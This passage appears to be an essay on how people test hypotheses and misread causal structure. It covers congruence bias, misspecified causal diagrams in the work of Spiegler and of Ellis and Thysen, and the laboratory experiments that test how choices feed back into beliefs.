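Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, interpreted this behaviour more kindly, as a *positive test strategy* in which people examine cases where they expect to find the property that interests them. This isn't necessarily a way of avoiding bad news, because a positive test can fail. If the rule had been "three consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by two" would have been too broad, and the positive test 1-3-5 would have shown this. No negative test could have, because a set that doesn't increase by two can't be three consecutive even numbers.

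Which kind of test is more likely to reveal a mistake depends on how common the property is. Let *t* be the share of all cases that have the property and *h* the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z*⁺ be the probability that a positive test contradicts the hypothesis, and *z*⁻ the probability that a negative test does. Then

$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{t}{h} + \frac{1-h}{h}\, z^-.$$

If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, so that *h* = *t*, this becomes

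$$z^+ = \frac{1-t}{t}\, z^-.$$

Positive tests are then more informative when fewer than half of all cases have the property, and much more so when the property is rare. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 will get a certain disease, and a researcher uses her theory to pick out 100 people, 60 of whom will get it. Of the people she picked, 40 in 100 contradict the theory, compared with 40 of the other 9,900, or about one in 250.

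People go wrong in Wason's task because it breaks the condition that *h* = *t*. About a sixth of all sequences of three numbers are increasing, but very few increase by exactly two. Klayman and Ha point out that people usually can't tell which situation they are in. Positive testing may be a sensible default, even though it fails badly in a task designed to make it fail.

People also have practical reasons for congruence bias. An employer who tests his hiring criteria by hiring those who meet them learns which of his hires are incompetent, but not which of the people he rejected were competent. That may suit him, because he has to work with the people he hires. Klayman and Ha cite experiments in which people paid more attention to wrongly accepted cases when they were rewarded for each success than when they were rewarded only for finding the rule.

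In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, participants did much better at Wason's task when the experimenter called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of answering "yes" or "no". Participants then treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. They used even fewer negative tests than usual, but solved the problem more often because a positive test of one hypothesis was a negative test of the other.

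### Choosing between diagnoses

The term *congruence* comes from research on how people choose diagnostic tests. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, used it to describe a preference for tests that are likely to come out positive if the favoured diagnosis is correct. People with this preference ignore how likely a positive result would be if the patient had something else.

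Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has disease A with probability 60% and disease B with probability 40%. She can order one of two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result with A | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a positive result with B | 85% | 5% |
| Probability of A after a positive result | 61% | 94% |
| Probability of A after a negative result | 50% | 44% |

A doctor with congruence bias prefers test 1 because it will probably come out positive if she is right. But it will probably also be positive if she is wrong, so she learns almost nothing from a positive result. Test 2 is much more useful, although it misses half of the patients with A.

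Congruence bias is easier to reduce than a firm belief would be. Baron and colleagues, among others, found that people think about alternatives more when a question mentions both hypotheses. When people can see how likely each answer is under both hypotheses, they mostly choose informative questions.

Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998), in *Selective hypothesis testing*, suggest that many biases of judgement that researchers had studied separately arise because people test hypotheses selectively. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to judgements of correlation, which would cover the participants who gave a useless medicine to most of their imaginary patients and then noticed mainly the recoveries.

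### A test that the doctor runs and misreads

Ellis and Thysen say that the plaque doctor shows congruence bias because she fails to test the hypothesis that the other treatment is better. But in their model she does test it, because logit choice makes her give *b* to some patients, and every one of them recovers. Wason's participants went wrong because they never proposed 1-2-3. The doctor is more like a participant who proposes 1-2-3, hears that it fits, and still believes that the numbers must increase by two.

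A larger trial makes this plainer. Suppose the doctor's hospital requires her to give *b* to 20 of her next 100 patients, and the results match the true rates exactly:

| Patients | Healthy | Diseased |
|---|---|---|
| On *a*, with plaque | 0 | 40 |
| On *a*, without plaque | 30 | 10 |
| On *b*, with plaque | 20 | 0 |

All 20 patients on *b* recover, compared with 30 of the 80 on *a*. But the doctor compares patients with and without plaque. Of the 60 with plaque, 20 are healthy (33%), compared with 30 of the 40 without it (75%). She concludes that plaque is harmful. Because *b* always causes plaque, she predicts that only 33% of patients would be healthy on *b*, compared with 54% on *a*. After the trial, she gives *b* to about one patient in 500.

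The 20 recoveries raised her estimate for patients with plaque from zero to 33%, so she hasn't ignored them. Given her diagram, she could learn nothing else from them. She also tests quite fairly whether plaque is harmful, by comparing patients who have it with patients who don't. Most of Wason's participants tested their rules less fairly.

She never tests whether treatment affects health in some way other than through plaque, though she could do so with the records she already has. Among her patients with plaque, all those who took *b* are healthy and all those who took *a* are diseased, which is very strong evidence against her diagram. She has congruence bias if the term includes looking only at the comparisons that one's own theory suggests, but not if it means choosing uninformative tests, as in the experiments of Wason and of Baron and colleagues.

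The doctor prescribes what she thinks is best, with random departures, and never prescribes a drug to learn something. Wason's participants lost nothing by proposing a set of numbers that didn't fit, but a doctor who gives a patient the treatment she believes is worse thinks she is harming him. Her preference for *a* therefore isn't evidence of a bad testing strategy, even when it leaves her with little information about *b*.

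The two errors can look the same from outside. A doctor who has settled on *a* and sees 2,000 patients a year for 30 years has a nearly even chance of never prescribing *b*. If she never does, her colleagues would correctly say that she had not tried it. They might then expect a modest trial to change her mind, as it would if she had only failed to test the alternative.

It would not change hers. Suppose she has treated 1,000 patients with *a* and now gives *b* to a series of new patients, who all recover. She would think *b* the better treatment only after curing 1,500 people with it. If she could then choose freely, she would still drift back to *a* unless she had already cured more than 1,900 people with *b*.

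## How much the feedback can cost the decision-maker

The doctor who has settled on *a* for almost everyone leaves 62.5% of her patients ill when *b* would have cured them. Her diagram would do harm even without feedback. To show how much harm comes from learning from her own patients, the table compares her with a colleague who has the same diagram and utilities but studies one set of old records and never looks at her own results. It gives the number of patients in 100 who stay ill needlessly.

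| Share on *a* in the old records | Colleague who uses only the old records | Doctor who keeps learning from her own patients |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 2 |
| 40% | 31 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 49 | 62.5 |

Feedback removes most of the harm from the mistake if 30% of the patients in the old records were on *a*, but doubles the harm if 40% were. Economists have tried to work out how large the harm can get.

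### Right on average

A perfect diagram keeps a person's average predictions correct, and Spiegler's proof of this is short. By reversing arrows in a perfect diagram, one can turn any variable into one without causes, and the new diagram yields the same beliefs from every dataset. A variable without causes enters the calculation with its plain frequency in the data, so the person gets that frequency right. A doctor's average prediction, weighted by how often she uses each treatment, therefore matches the share of her patients who are healthy. (This assumes that she sees no confounders.)

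The weights are the weakness of this guarantee. Let *r* be the share of patients on *a*, and let *e*(*a*) and *e*(*b*) be the errors in her two predictions. Then

$$r\,e(a) + (1-r)\,e(b) = 0.$$

A doctor's accurate forecasts are not evidence that she is choosing well. If she gives *a* to 99 patients in 100, overrating it by half a point offsets underrating *b* by 49.5 points in her overall forecast. In the worst of her three equilibria, the plaque doctor expects about 3/8 of her patients to be healthy, and about 3/8 are, because she hardly ever prescribes the treatment she is wrong about.

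The guarantee is more useful against people who would profit from an average error. In another of Spiegler's examples, a firm can pay for sponsored reviews. Suppose half its products are good. A good product earns one star and a bad one none, and sponsorship adds a star. Consumers know how common sponsorship is but think it is equally common for good and bad products, so their diagram is quality → review ← sponsorship, which is imperfect.

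If sponsoring a review costs a tenth of what the firm gains when a consumer goes from being certain a product is bad to being certain it is good, the firm does best to sponsor 40% of its bad products and none of its good ones. Out of 100 products, all 50 good ones and 20 of the 50 bad ones then have one star. Consumers think each of these 70 has an 80% chance of being good, when the true figure is 71%, so they expect 56 good products in total instead of 50. Even if sponsorship were almost free, the firm could raise the number they expect only to about 56.25. With a perfect diagram, consumers would expect 50 however the firm used sponsorship, so the firm would have no reason to pay for it. Even an imperfect diagram gives correct averages if all the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

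### How far a wrong model can mislead when the data are fixed

People can be right about averages and still make large errors about how variables are related. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019) examines how large these errors can be. In the paper, an analyst wants to convince an audience that one variable strongly affects another. The analyst can't change the data but can choose which mediators to put in the model.

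For example, two dice rolls are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.71 with their total. An analyst who assumed that the first roll affects the total and the total affects the second roll would multiply the two correlations and report a correlation of 0.5 between the rolls.

No single mediator can do better. If two variables are unrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third variable add up to at most 1, so the product of the correlations is largest when each square is one half.

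Real data can come close to this limit. In World Health Organization figures, the correlation across countries between urban population and deaths from liver cancer is 0.05. Eliaz and colleagues raise it to 0.43 by using coal consumption as the mediator, which also makes a story about pollution plausible.

Longer chains allow larger errors. If the true correlation is *c* and the analyst uses *m* mediators, the largest correlation that the model can suggest is

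$$\left(\cos\frac{\arccos c}{m+1}\right)^{m+1}.$$

We can picture a correlation as the cosine of the angle between two variables, so unrelated variables are at right angles. The mediators divide the angle between the two ends of the chain into equal steps, and the chain loses less correlation when the steps are smaller.

| Number of mediators | Largest suggested correlation if the true one is 0 | If the true one is −0.5 |
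|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All these chains are perfect diagrams and reproduce each variable's average and variance correctly, so an audience that checked only one variable at a time would find nothing wrong.

These are worst cases. When Eliaz and colleagues let the analyst choose from only ten possible mediators, the false correlations were modest, and they approached 0.5 only with hundreds. An analyst with one diagram and no preferred answer would usually be less wrong. In these cases, the data also stay the same whatever the audience does with the result.

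### Chess and mathematics

Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, studies people whose actions do change the data. These people compare outcomes with and without an action but overlook confounders. For instance, parents wonder whether chess would make their children better at mathematics. Playing makes no difference, but the children who like chess are exactly those who are good at mathematics.

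Suppose 20 children in 100 like chess. A parent gains 1 from having a child who is good at mathematics and loses 0.5 by making a child play against her wishes. If earlier parents followed their children's wishes, every player in the records is good at mathematics and no other child is. Parents who mistake this for the effect of chess put its benefit at 1 and make the other 80 children play, losing 40 in total.

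But those 80 children then enter the records as chess players who are bad at mathematics, and chess looks less useful to later parents. In equilibrium, 20 of the 80 play unwillingly. Half of the 40 players are then good at mathematics, and none of the other 60 children are, so chess seems to be worth 0.5, exactly its cost. The loss is 20 × 0.5 = 10, a quarter of the loss with fixed records.

To generalise, let γ be the share of children who like chess, θ the cost of making a child play, and *w* the share who play unwillingly. The perceived benefit is γ/(γ + *w*). Setting this equal to θ gives *w* = γ(1 − θ)/θ, so the loss per child is

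$$\theta w = \gamma(1-\theta).$$

This holds if θ is above γ. Below that, all the children play and the loss is θ(1 − γ). With γ = 0.2, the results for 100 children are as follows:

| Cost of making a child play | Unwilling players | Loss with feedback | Loss with fixed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 72 |

Feedback helps most where the mistake would do the most harm. Parents accept a high cost only if chess seems very beneficial, and it can seem that beneficial only if few unwilling children play. The loss per child never exceeds γ(1 − γ), which is at most a quarter of the value of being good at mathematics. But this limit applies only once behaviour has settled. The first parents to misread the records still lose the full 40, and Spiegler leaves open whether learning leads to equilibrium in general.

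Acting on a mistaken belief can even make it harmless. In his work on reverse causality, Spiegler considers people who forecast inflation from money growth. Inflation affects employment, but they think employment affects inflation and is independent of money growth. Suppose money growth points to inflation 4 points above normal. If employment responds to all inflation, and both variables are equally noisy, people forecast only 2 points above normal, because they give half the weight to employment and expect it to be normal. If employment responds only to inflation that people didn't expect, they correctly forecast 4 points. Employment then reflects only their forecasting errors and random noise, which are unrelated to money growth, so using it in the forecast does no harm.

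Spiegler describes a different mistake in the same setting, where a health authority overlooks that people become careless when it tightens restrictions. The authority restricts too little, and its error grows as people react more strongly.

### People who take different things into account

Some parents might compare only children from similar families. This is called controlling for family background. In Spiegler's model, each person has a set *C* of variables that she controls for. If *x*<sub>C</sub> stands for their values in her case, and *y* for the outcome, she estimates the effect of the action as

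$$\Delta_C(x) = E(y \mid a=1, x_C) - E(y \mid a=0, x_C).$$

She goes against her taste only if this estimate is at least the cost θ. The data combine everyone's choices, and in equilibrium each person chooses optimally given her own estimate. As in personal equilibrium, small trembles ensure that the data include both actions.

How much people's mistakes hurt them depends on whether their sets of controls are *nested*, meaning that for any two people with different sets, one controls for everything the other does and more. The simplest case is a useless preventive treatment that nobody would take for its own sake. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, and 90% of the young and 50% of the old are healthy. Some people control for age and others control for nothing.

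If old records came from a clinic where 80% of the young and 20% of the old took the treatment, 82% of those who took it would be healthy, compared with 58% of the rest. Anyone who ignored age would conclude that the treatment raises the chance of being healthy by 24 percentage points. But this mistake can't last once the records come from people's own choices. People who control for age see no benefit and don't take the treatment, while those who ignore age are equally likely to take it whether young or old. Users and non-users therefore have the same mix of ages, and 70% of each group are healthy. The apparent benefit disappears, and nobody takes the treatment.

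The same reasoning works for any number of nested sets. The people with the most controls account for everything that anyone else responds to, so they see no effect and all make the same choice. The people with the next-largest set then also control for everything that anyone still responds to, and so on down to those who control for nothing.

This argument fails if people control for different things. In Spiegler's example, firms consult either a financial or a technical analyst. Suppose there are 400 firms, 100 with each combination of good or bad finances and good or bad technology. Only firms with both good finances and good technology make a profit, and a costly expansion doesn't change which firms do. In each group, half the firms have a financial analyst and half a technical one, and each firm expands if its analyst finds good news.

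The financial analysts look at the 200 firms with good finances. Of these, 150 expanded, and 100 of those made a profit. None of the 50 that held back made a profit, so expansion seems to raise the chance of profit by 67 percentage points. But those 50 held back because their technical analysts had found bad technology. The technical analysts make the corresponding mistake, so each group's choices create the correlation that misleads the other. Half of all firms expand and gain nothing by it, and they continue as long as expansion costs less than two thirds of what a profit is worth.

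If the firms with technical analysts dismissed them and controlled for nothing, the sets of control variables would be nested and no firm would expand. Controlling for an extra relevant variable can therefore make everyone worse off.

Spiegler proves the following limits on the average loss, measured as a fraction of the largest possible difference in the outcome. Here γ is the share of people who like the action.

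| Situation | Largest loss, nested controls | Largest loss, other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody likes the action | 0 | close to 1 |
| Tastes differ, and the outcome depends only on taste | γ(1 − γ), at most 1/4 | the larger of γ and 1 − γ |
| Tastes differ, and the outcome may also depend on other variables | unknown | close to 1 |

With fixed data, the loss could be close to 1 in every row. Nested controls don't remove the loss when tastes differ, because nobody can control for taste. But if the outcome depends only on taste, nested controls ensure that everyone agrees about the direction of the effect. All parents then think that chess helps, and only children who dislike it lose out. If some parents control for country of origin and others for social class, some may conclude that chess helps and others that it harms. In one of Spiegler's examples, half of all children do the opposite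 of what they like.

The low limits are more informative than the high ones, which come from worst-case examples that Spiegler built. All the limits assume that the action has no effect. If the action has a real effect that adds to those of other causes, the limits shrink in proportion to the share of the outcome left to those other causes.

People who control for the right variable can also help those who don't. In Spiegler's example of extreme sports, the young like the sport more than the old do and are less prone to injury. Suppose 90% of the young and 10% of the old like it, and taking part raises anyone's risk of injury by 50 percentage points. If everyone ignores age and follows their taste, 55% of participants get injured, compared with 45% of non-participants, so the sport seems to add only 10 points. People who control for age see the full 50-point increase and stay away, whether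 they are young or old. If they make up a third of the population, the injury rate among non-participants falls to 35%, and the sport seems to add 20 points. People who ignore age would then also give up the sport if they valued it at less than 20 points of risk.

### When feedback corrects and when it entrenches

Feedback corrects a mistake when acting on it adds cases that weaken the misleading correlation. Unwilling chess players are such cases, and so are days on which a person takes the useless supplement and has the disease without its symptom. Correction also works better when acting on the belief is costly, because people stop once the perceived benefit falls below the cost.

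Feedback entrenches a mistake when the favoured action produces a pattern in the data that makes the alternative look worse. The more often the plaque doctor prescribes *a*, the more harmful plaque looks, which makes *b* look worse. High stakes strengthen this effect.

It also matters who acts on the belief. Spiegler cites the economist Emily Oster's work on food supplements. People who follow health advice tend to look after themselves in other ways too, so once experts recommend a supplement, healthier people start taking it and it looks more effective. With chess, by contrast, the belief draws in children who are bad at mathematics.

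Spiegler speculates that errors about causes may be so common because they do little harm in everyday life. I find this plausible for people who compare outcomes directly and whose controls are nested, but not for people who judge an action by a mediator. The plaque doctor's diagram is perfect and nobody around her misleads her, yet she loses 62.5% of what is at stake, which is 2.5 times the parents' maximum loss.

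## Experiments that test the feedback directly

The doctor and the parents lose as much as they do only if people behave as the theory assumes, which means they estimate effects through a causal diagram, act on the estimates, and keep the diagram when new records come in. Most experiments on the individual biases leave out part of this process. The participants who gave imaginary medicines had no mediator to misread, and the students who inherited investments had no records.

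The economists Sandro Ambuehl and Jindi Huang had participants play 100 rounds of Dieter's Dilemma, the problem of the useless supplement that hides a symptom. Participants chose whether to take an action that affected an intermediate variable but never the outcome. Each variable had two possible values. Afterwards, participants stated what effect they thought each variable had on the others and drew a diagram of what caused what. The paper was still unpublished in April 2026, when Ambuehl and colleagues summarised its results in their review.

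### The direction of the choices

Personal equilibrium predicts how often people will take the useless action and how this frequency should change with the details of the problem. One such detail is how reliable the symptom is. Suppose a blood reading is normal if a person takes the supplement or is healthy, except that it comes out wrong with probability ε. She is healthy in half of all rounds, whatever she does. If she believes the chain supplement → reading → health and takes the supplement in a share *r* of rounds, the benefit she perceives is

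$$\frac{s^2(1-r)}{2(1-s^2r^2)}, \qquad \text{with } s = 1-2\varepsilon.$$

With no errors, this equals 1/(2(1 + *r*)), as in the original example. The table shows how errors reduce her equilibrium use of the supplement if it costs a quarter of what a healthy round is worth. The last column assumes logit choice, with a utility of 10 for a healthy round and a cost of 2.5.

| Readings that are wrong | Rounds with supplement, exact maximisation | Rounds with supplement, logit choice |
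|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 64% |
| 5% | 52% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% | 41% |
| 15% | 0% | 32% |

A different rule for the intermediate variable makes the feedback reinforce the mistake. Suppose a light comes on only if a person presses a button and the outcome is good, though the button doesn't affect the outcome. Someone who believes that the button causes the light, which in turn causes the outcome, perceives a benefit of 1/(2(2 − *r*)) from pressing. This rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as *r*, the frequency with which she presses, increases. If pressing costs 1/3, the perceived benefit is below the cost when she rarely presses and above it when she nearly always does, so either habit can persist.

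Ambuehl and Huang varied the problem's parameters to raise the predicted frequency of the action, and varied the rule for the intermediate variable to create more than one equilibrium. Choices moved in the predicted directions. This is better evidence for the mechanism than people taking a useless action, because someone who simply preferred acting to doing nothing would act equally often in every version.

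### The size of the response

The changes were much smaller than the theory predicts. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that this may be because people choose partly at random. In the table, when the share of wrong readings rises from 0% to 15%, someone who maximises exactly goes from always taking the supplement to never taking it, whereas use under logit choice falls by only 32 percentage points. A weak response is therefore a problem for the version of the theory with exact maximisation, but Ellis and Thysen's model can accommodate much of it.

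Ambuehl and Huang also found that many participants reported effects only a quarter as large as the associations in the data. Such underestimation could protect someone with a wrong diagram. Suppose the supplement costs a tenth of what a healthy round is worth, and the readings contain no errors. A person who believes the chain and estimates it correctly takes the supplement in every round. If she perceives only a quarter of the benefit that the chain implies, she takes it in one round out of four.

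The underestimation may result partly from using variables with only two values. The psychologist Bob Rehder ran an experiment with continuous variables, which carry more information per observation, and found that people's average estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the true values.

In *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a new online experiment to find out at what stage the response disappears. Each problem has 80 rounds. They planned for 1,080 participants and later raised the target to 1,440. They mainly analyze the last 30 rounds, when participants have less reason to experiment, and add a high-stakes decision in which experimenting has no value.

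The *Analysis Plan for "Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions"* compares the version in which the action is useless with two other tasks. The first has only an action and an outcome, and measures how strongly beliefs and choices respond to a simple, real effect. In the second, the action works through the intermediate variable, as participants in the useless version are meant to believe it does. The researchers match the data in this second task and the useless version so that a person who sees both through the chain should behave identically in them. If people responded weakly in both, the weakness would come from how they learn and choose in general. If they acted much more often when the action worked, they must have noticed something in the useless version that the chain leaves out.

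The new experiment also includes a problem much like the one about chess, in which participants see a signal related to the outcome before they choose. Acting costs less or earns more when the signal is favourable, so participants will tend to act when the outcome would have been good anyway, and they may credit the action for it. A more informative signal is predicted to make people act more often, whichever signal they see.

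An experiment on overconfidence also casts doubt on the size of the feedback. *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning* (Özyılmaz, 2023) studies people who overrate their own ability, like the artist who blames weak demand for his poor sales. As the theory predicts, they became too pessimistic about their environment, and their actions got steadily worse. But the theory also predicts that they would do worse when their actions influenced the feedback they received than when they didn't, and this did not happen. In Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment, too, behaviour shifted less than half as much as naive learning would imply. The evidence that a wrong model leads to bad choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that those choices make beliefs still worse.

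### Whether beliefs fit a diagram

People might choose roughly as the theory predicts without having anything like a causal diagram in mind. Ambuehl and Huang therefore tested whether all of a participant's beliefs about a problem could come from a single diagram.

In Dieter's Dilemma, the supplement can look helpful only to a dieter who believes in a chain, where the supplement changes the blood reading and the reading changes health. A dieter who believes the supplement affects health directly does not misjudge it, as long as she sees no other route or recognises that the supplement also affects the reading. If she thinks the supplement and the reading are separate, unrelated causes of health, she will conclude that the supplement is harmful. Anyone who believes the chain must also think that the supplement would do nothing if somebody held the reading fixed, since it has no other way to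 work. Participants' beliefs violated this prediction.

They might instead have been unsure which diagram was right and averaged the predictions of several. This theory allows more beliefs, but it still rules some out. Suppose 10% of readings are wrong. Without the supplement, 90% of people with a normal reading are healthy, as are 10% of those with an abnormal one. With it, half are healthy whatever the reading. A diagram in which both the supplement and the reading affect health directly therefore implies that the supplement lowers the chance of health by 40 points when the reading is held at normal and raises it by 40 points when the reading is held at abnormal. Every other diagram that treats the supplement as a free choice implies no effect in either case. However a person weights these diagrams, the two effects she predicts must add up to zero, so she can't consistently believe that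 the supplement helps by 20 points at both readings.

Ambuehl and Huang's data also rejected the restrictions for mixtures. The beliefs were still about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of diagrams than randomly generated beliefs would be, though much of the variation remained unexplained.

The diagrams that people drew predicted neither their choices nor their stated beliefs about particular effects, although those stated beliefs predicted their choices well. In an early summary of the experiment (slides from September 2025), Ambuehl and colleagues reported that people form the wrong diagram but don't choose in line with it, possibly because they misjudge how strong its links are. Another possibility is that the drawings don't mean what an economist takes them to mean. In the theory, most of a diagram's assumptions come from the arrows it leaves out, but a participant may leave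 an arrow out because she hasn't thought about it.

These results complicate the use of Ellis and Thysen's method to infer a person's diagram from her choices. If her beliefs only roughly resemble a mixture of diagrams, the method may still return a diagram, but it would summarise her behaviour rather than describe how she thinks.

### Giving people a diagram

Another way to test whether diagrams matter is to suggest different ones to people who have the same data. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants a table with 16 equally common combinations of a choice (blue or green), a variable *Z* and an outcome *Y*, which could be on or off. The labels were abstract so that people wouldn't bring in beliefs from elsewhere. In one version, the rows were as follows:

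| Choice | *Y* on, *Z* = 1 | *Y* on, *Z* = 0 | *Y* off, *Z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Green | 0 | 4 | 4 |

*Y* is on half the time with either colour. But a person who believes the chain choice → *Z* → *Y* notices that *Z* is 1 in half of the blue rows and in none of the green ones, and that *Y* is on in all four rows where *Z* is 1 and in four of the other twelve. So she predicts that *Y* will be on with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔ if she chooses blue, and ⅓ if she chooses green.

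Participants chose how often to play blue. They earned a dollar when *Y* was on and paid a cost for moving away from an even split. Someone who compared the colours directly would choose blue 50% of the time, and a believer in the chain would choose it 75% of the time. If a person thought instead that her choice and *Z* were separate causes of *Y*, she would choose blue between 22% and 41% of the time. (The exact figure depends on what she expects from green when *Z* is 1, which never occurs in the table.)

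Charles and Kendall suggested these diagrams through short pieces of advice that described a true pattern in the table and recommended a colour. The advice moved choices in the predicted directions, both online and with university students in a laboratory. In another version of the table, *Y* was on in a third of the blue rows and two thirds of the green ones. Even with this table, advice based on the chain led many people to choose blue more often than green.

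People may simply have followed the recommendation. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that telling participants which colour to choose, without any explanation, had similar effects. To check for this, Charles and Kendall also gave the chain advice alongside a table that didn't contain the pattern it described. Of the 1,527 online participants, 803 passed this check, and the advice still affected their choices when the table did contain the pattern. These participants were evidently looking at the data, although this doesn't prove they calculated anything like the two thirds.

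When participants saw two conflicting pieces of advice, their choices tended to fall in between. Asked how likely each causal story was, 92% gave some probability to both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each person believes in a single fixed diagram, and it is another reason the response in Dieter's Dilemma might be small. A person who gives equal weight to the chain and the true diagram perceives only half the benefit that the chain implies.

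Participants saw no results until the end, so their choices couldn't influence what they learned. The experiment tests how people interpret a fixed dataset, but not how their choices shape the data.

It also gives some support to the assumption that people's diagrams are perfect. About half of the participants leaned towards blue before receiving any advice. When Charles and Kendall asked people to write advice for others, roughly half of it described a causal relationship that didn't exist. About 15% closely resembled the chain, but hardly any matched the imperfect diagram, in which the choice and *Z* are separate causes. The people who wrote chain advice chose badly themselves and misled those who read it.

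### Whether choosing changes the diagram

In Spiegler's theory and in Ellis and Thysen's, a person's choices affect her data but not her diagram. Fan (2023), in *Essays on belief formation*, argues that choices affect the diagram too, and that people who can choose a variable's value tend to form models that exaggerate its effect.

Fan's participants learn from a dataset with several variables, make choices involving one variable that the experimenter selects at random, and then state which variables affect the outcome. Their choices come too late to change the dataset, so misleading records can't explain the exaggeration. *Choice-induced Misspecified Mental Models* (Fan, 2025) reports that the earlier study also ruled out selective learning about that variable as the main cause.

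An experimenter who found that people believe more strongly in actions they have taken could mistake Fan's effect for the feedback loop. The two should respond differently to a change in the data, because the belief in the loop depends on how often the person acts and on the intermediate variable, whereas Fan's effect needs no intermediate variable.

It also involves a different mistake. Fan's participants must be misjudging the data as well as the diagram, because an unnecessary arrow from action to outcome does no harm to someone who estimates it correctly from plenty of data.

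Fan registered a follow-up in August 2025 with 3,200 participants in four groups. Participants in one group state their beliefs before choosing. Those in another learn, after choosing but before stating their beliefs, that their choice won't affect their pay, which should weaken any wish to believe that the choice mattered. Fan had posted no results in the registry.

### Whether people keep a wrong diagram

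The loop can continue only if people keep the diagram that misleads them. In Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, many participants quickly discarded one. In each round, participants decided how much to invest by following one of two advisers. Each adviser recommended an amount based on a causal model of how the investment, the payoff and two other variables were related. One or both of the models could be wrong. Participants could look at 18 charts, which showed the correlation between each pair of variables, both overall and with a third variable held fixed.

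About three fifths of participants consistently rejected models that contradicted the data. Another fifth noticed a contradiction only if it appeared in an overall correlation, and half of that group noticed it only when a model claimed a direct effect that wasn't there. The remaining fifth made no consistent use of the data.

These results suggest that some wrong diagrams are easier to expose than others. A believer in the useless supplement expects people who take it to be ill less often, and she could see from one chart of the overall correlation that they aren't. The doctor who attends only to tangles is right to expect *a* to do better than *b* overall, so she can find her mistake only by comparing patients with the same tangles status, a type of comparison that two fifths of participants failed to use reliably.

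Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, made no difference. The paper's introduction attributes the remaining failures to limited motivation, but the later review attributes them to limited ability. The review's explanation fits better, since people who were merely unmotivated should have tried harder for more money.

Participants had an advantage over the doctor because they could see a rival model. They mostly checked the correlations on which the two advisers disagreed. Few looked at the chart of investment against payoff, which would have directly shown the effect of their action, and virtually none relied on it alone. When both models were wrong, participants tended to choose the one with fewer contradictions, even if the other led to a better investment. Someone with only one model has no disagreement to investigate, so the experiment is compatible with the idea that wrong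 diagrams persist because people don't think of alternatives.

People can also work out reasonable models by themselves. Guillaume Fréchette, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel showed participants tables of data on three variables, each with two possible values, and let them take notes. They then took the tables away and asked participants to make predictions using only their notes. Ambuehl and Thysen report that about three fifths of participants could learn and reproduce the structure of the data.

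When the true structure was a chain, people often mistakenly added a direct link from the first variable to the last. In Dieter's Dilemma, this mistake would protect a person, because the feedback arises only if she leaves a link out.

These participants saw whole tables or finished charts, but a doctor sees her patients one at a time. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman in which people watched a three-variable system for 50 trials, then picked its structure from five options no better than chance. People usually do better when they can intervene. In another experiment, participants could set any of three variables and picked the right diagram out of two 87% of the time. The doctor can intervene only by setting the treatment, so she can't give a patient plaque to see whether it makes him ill.
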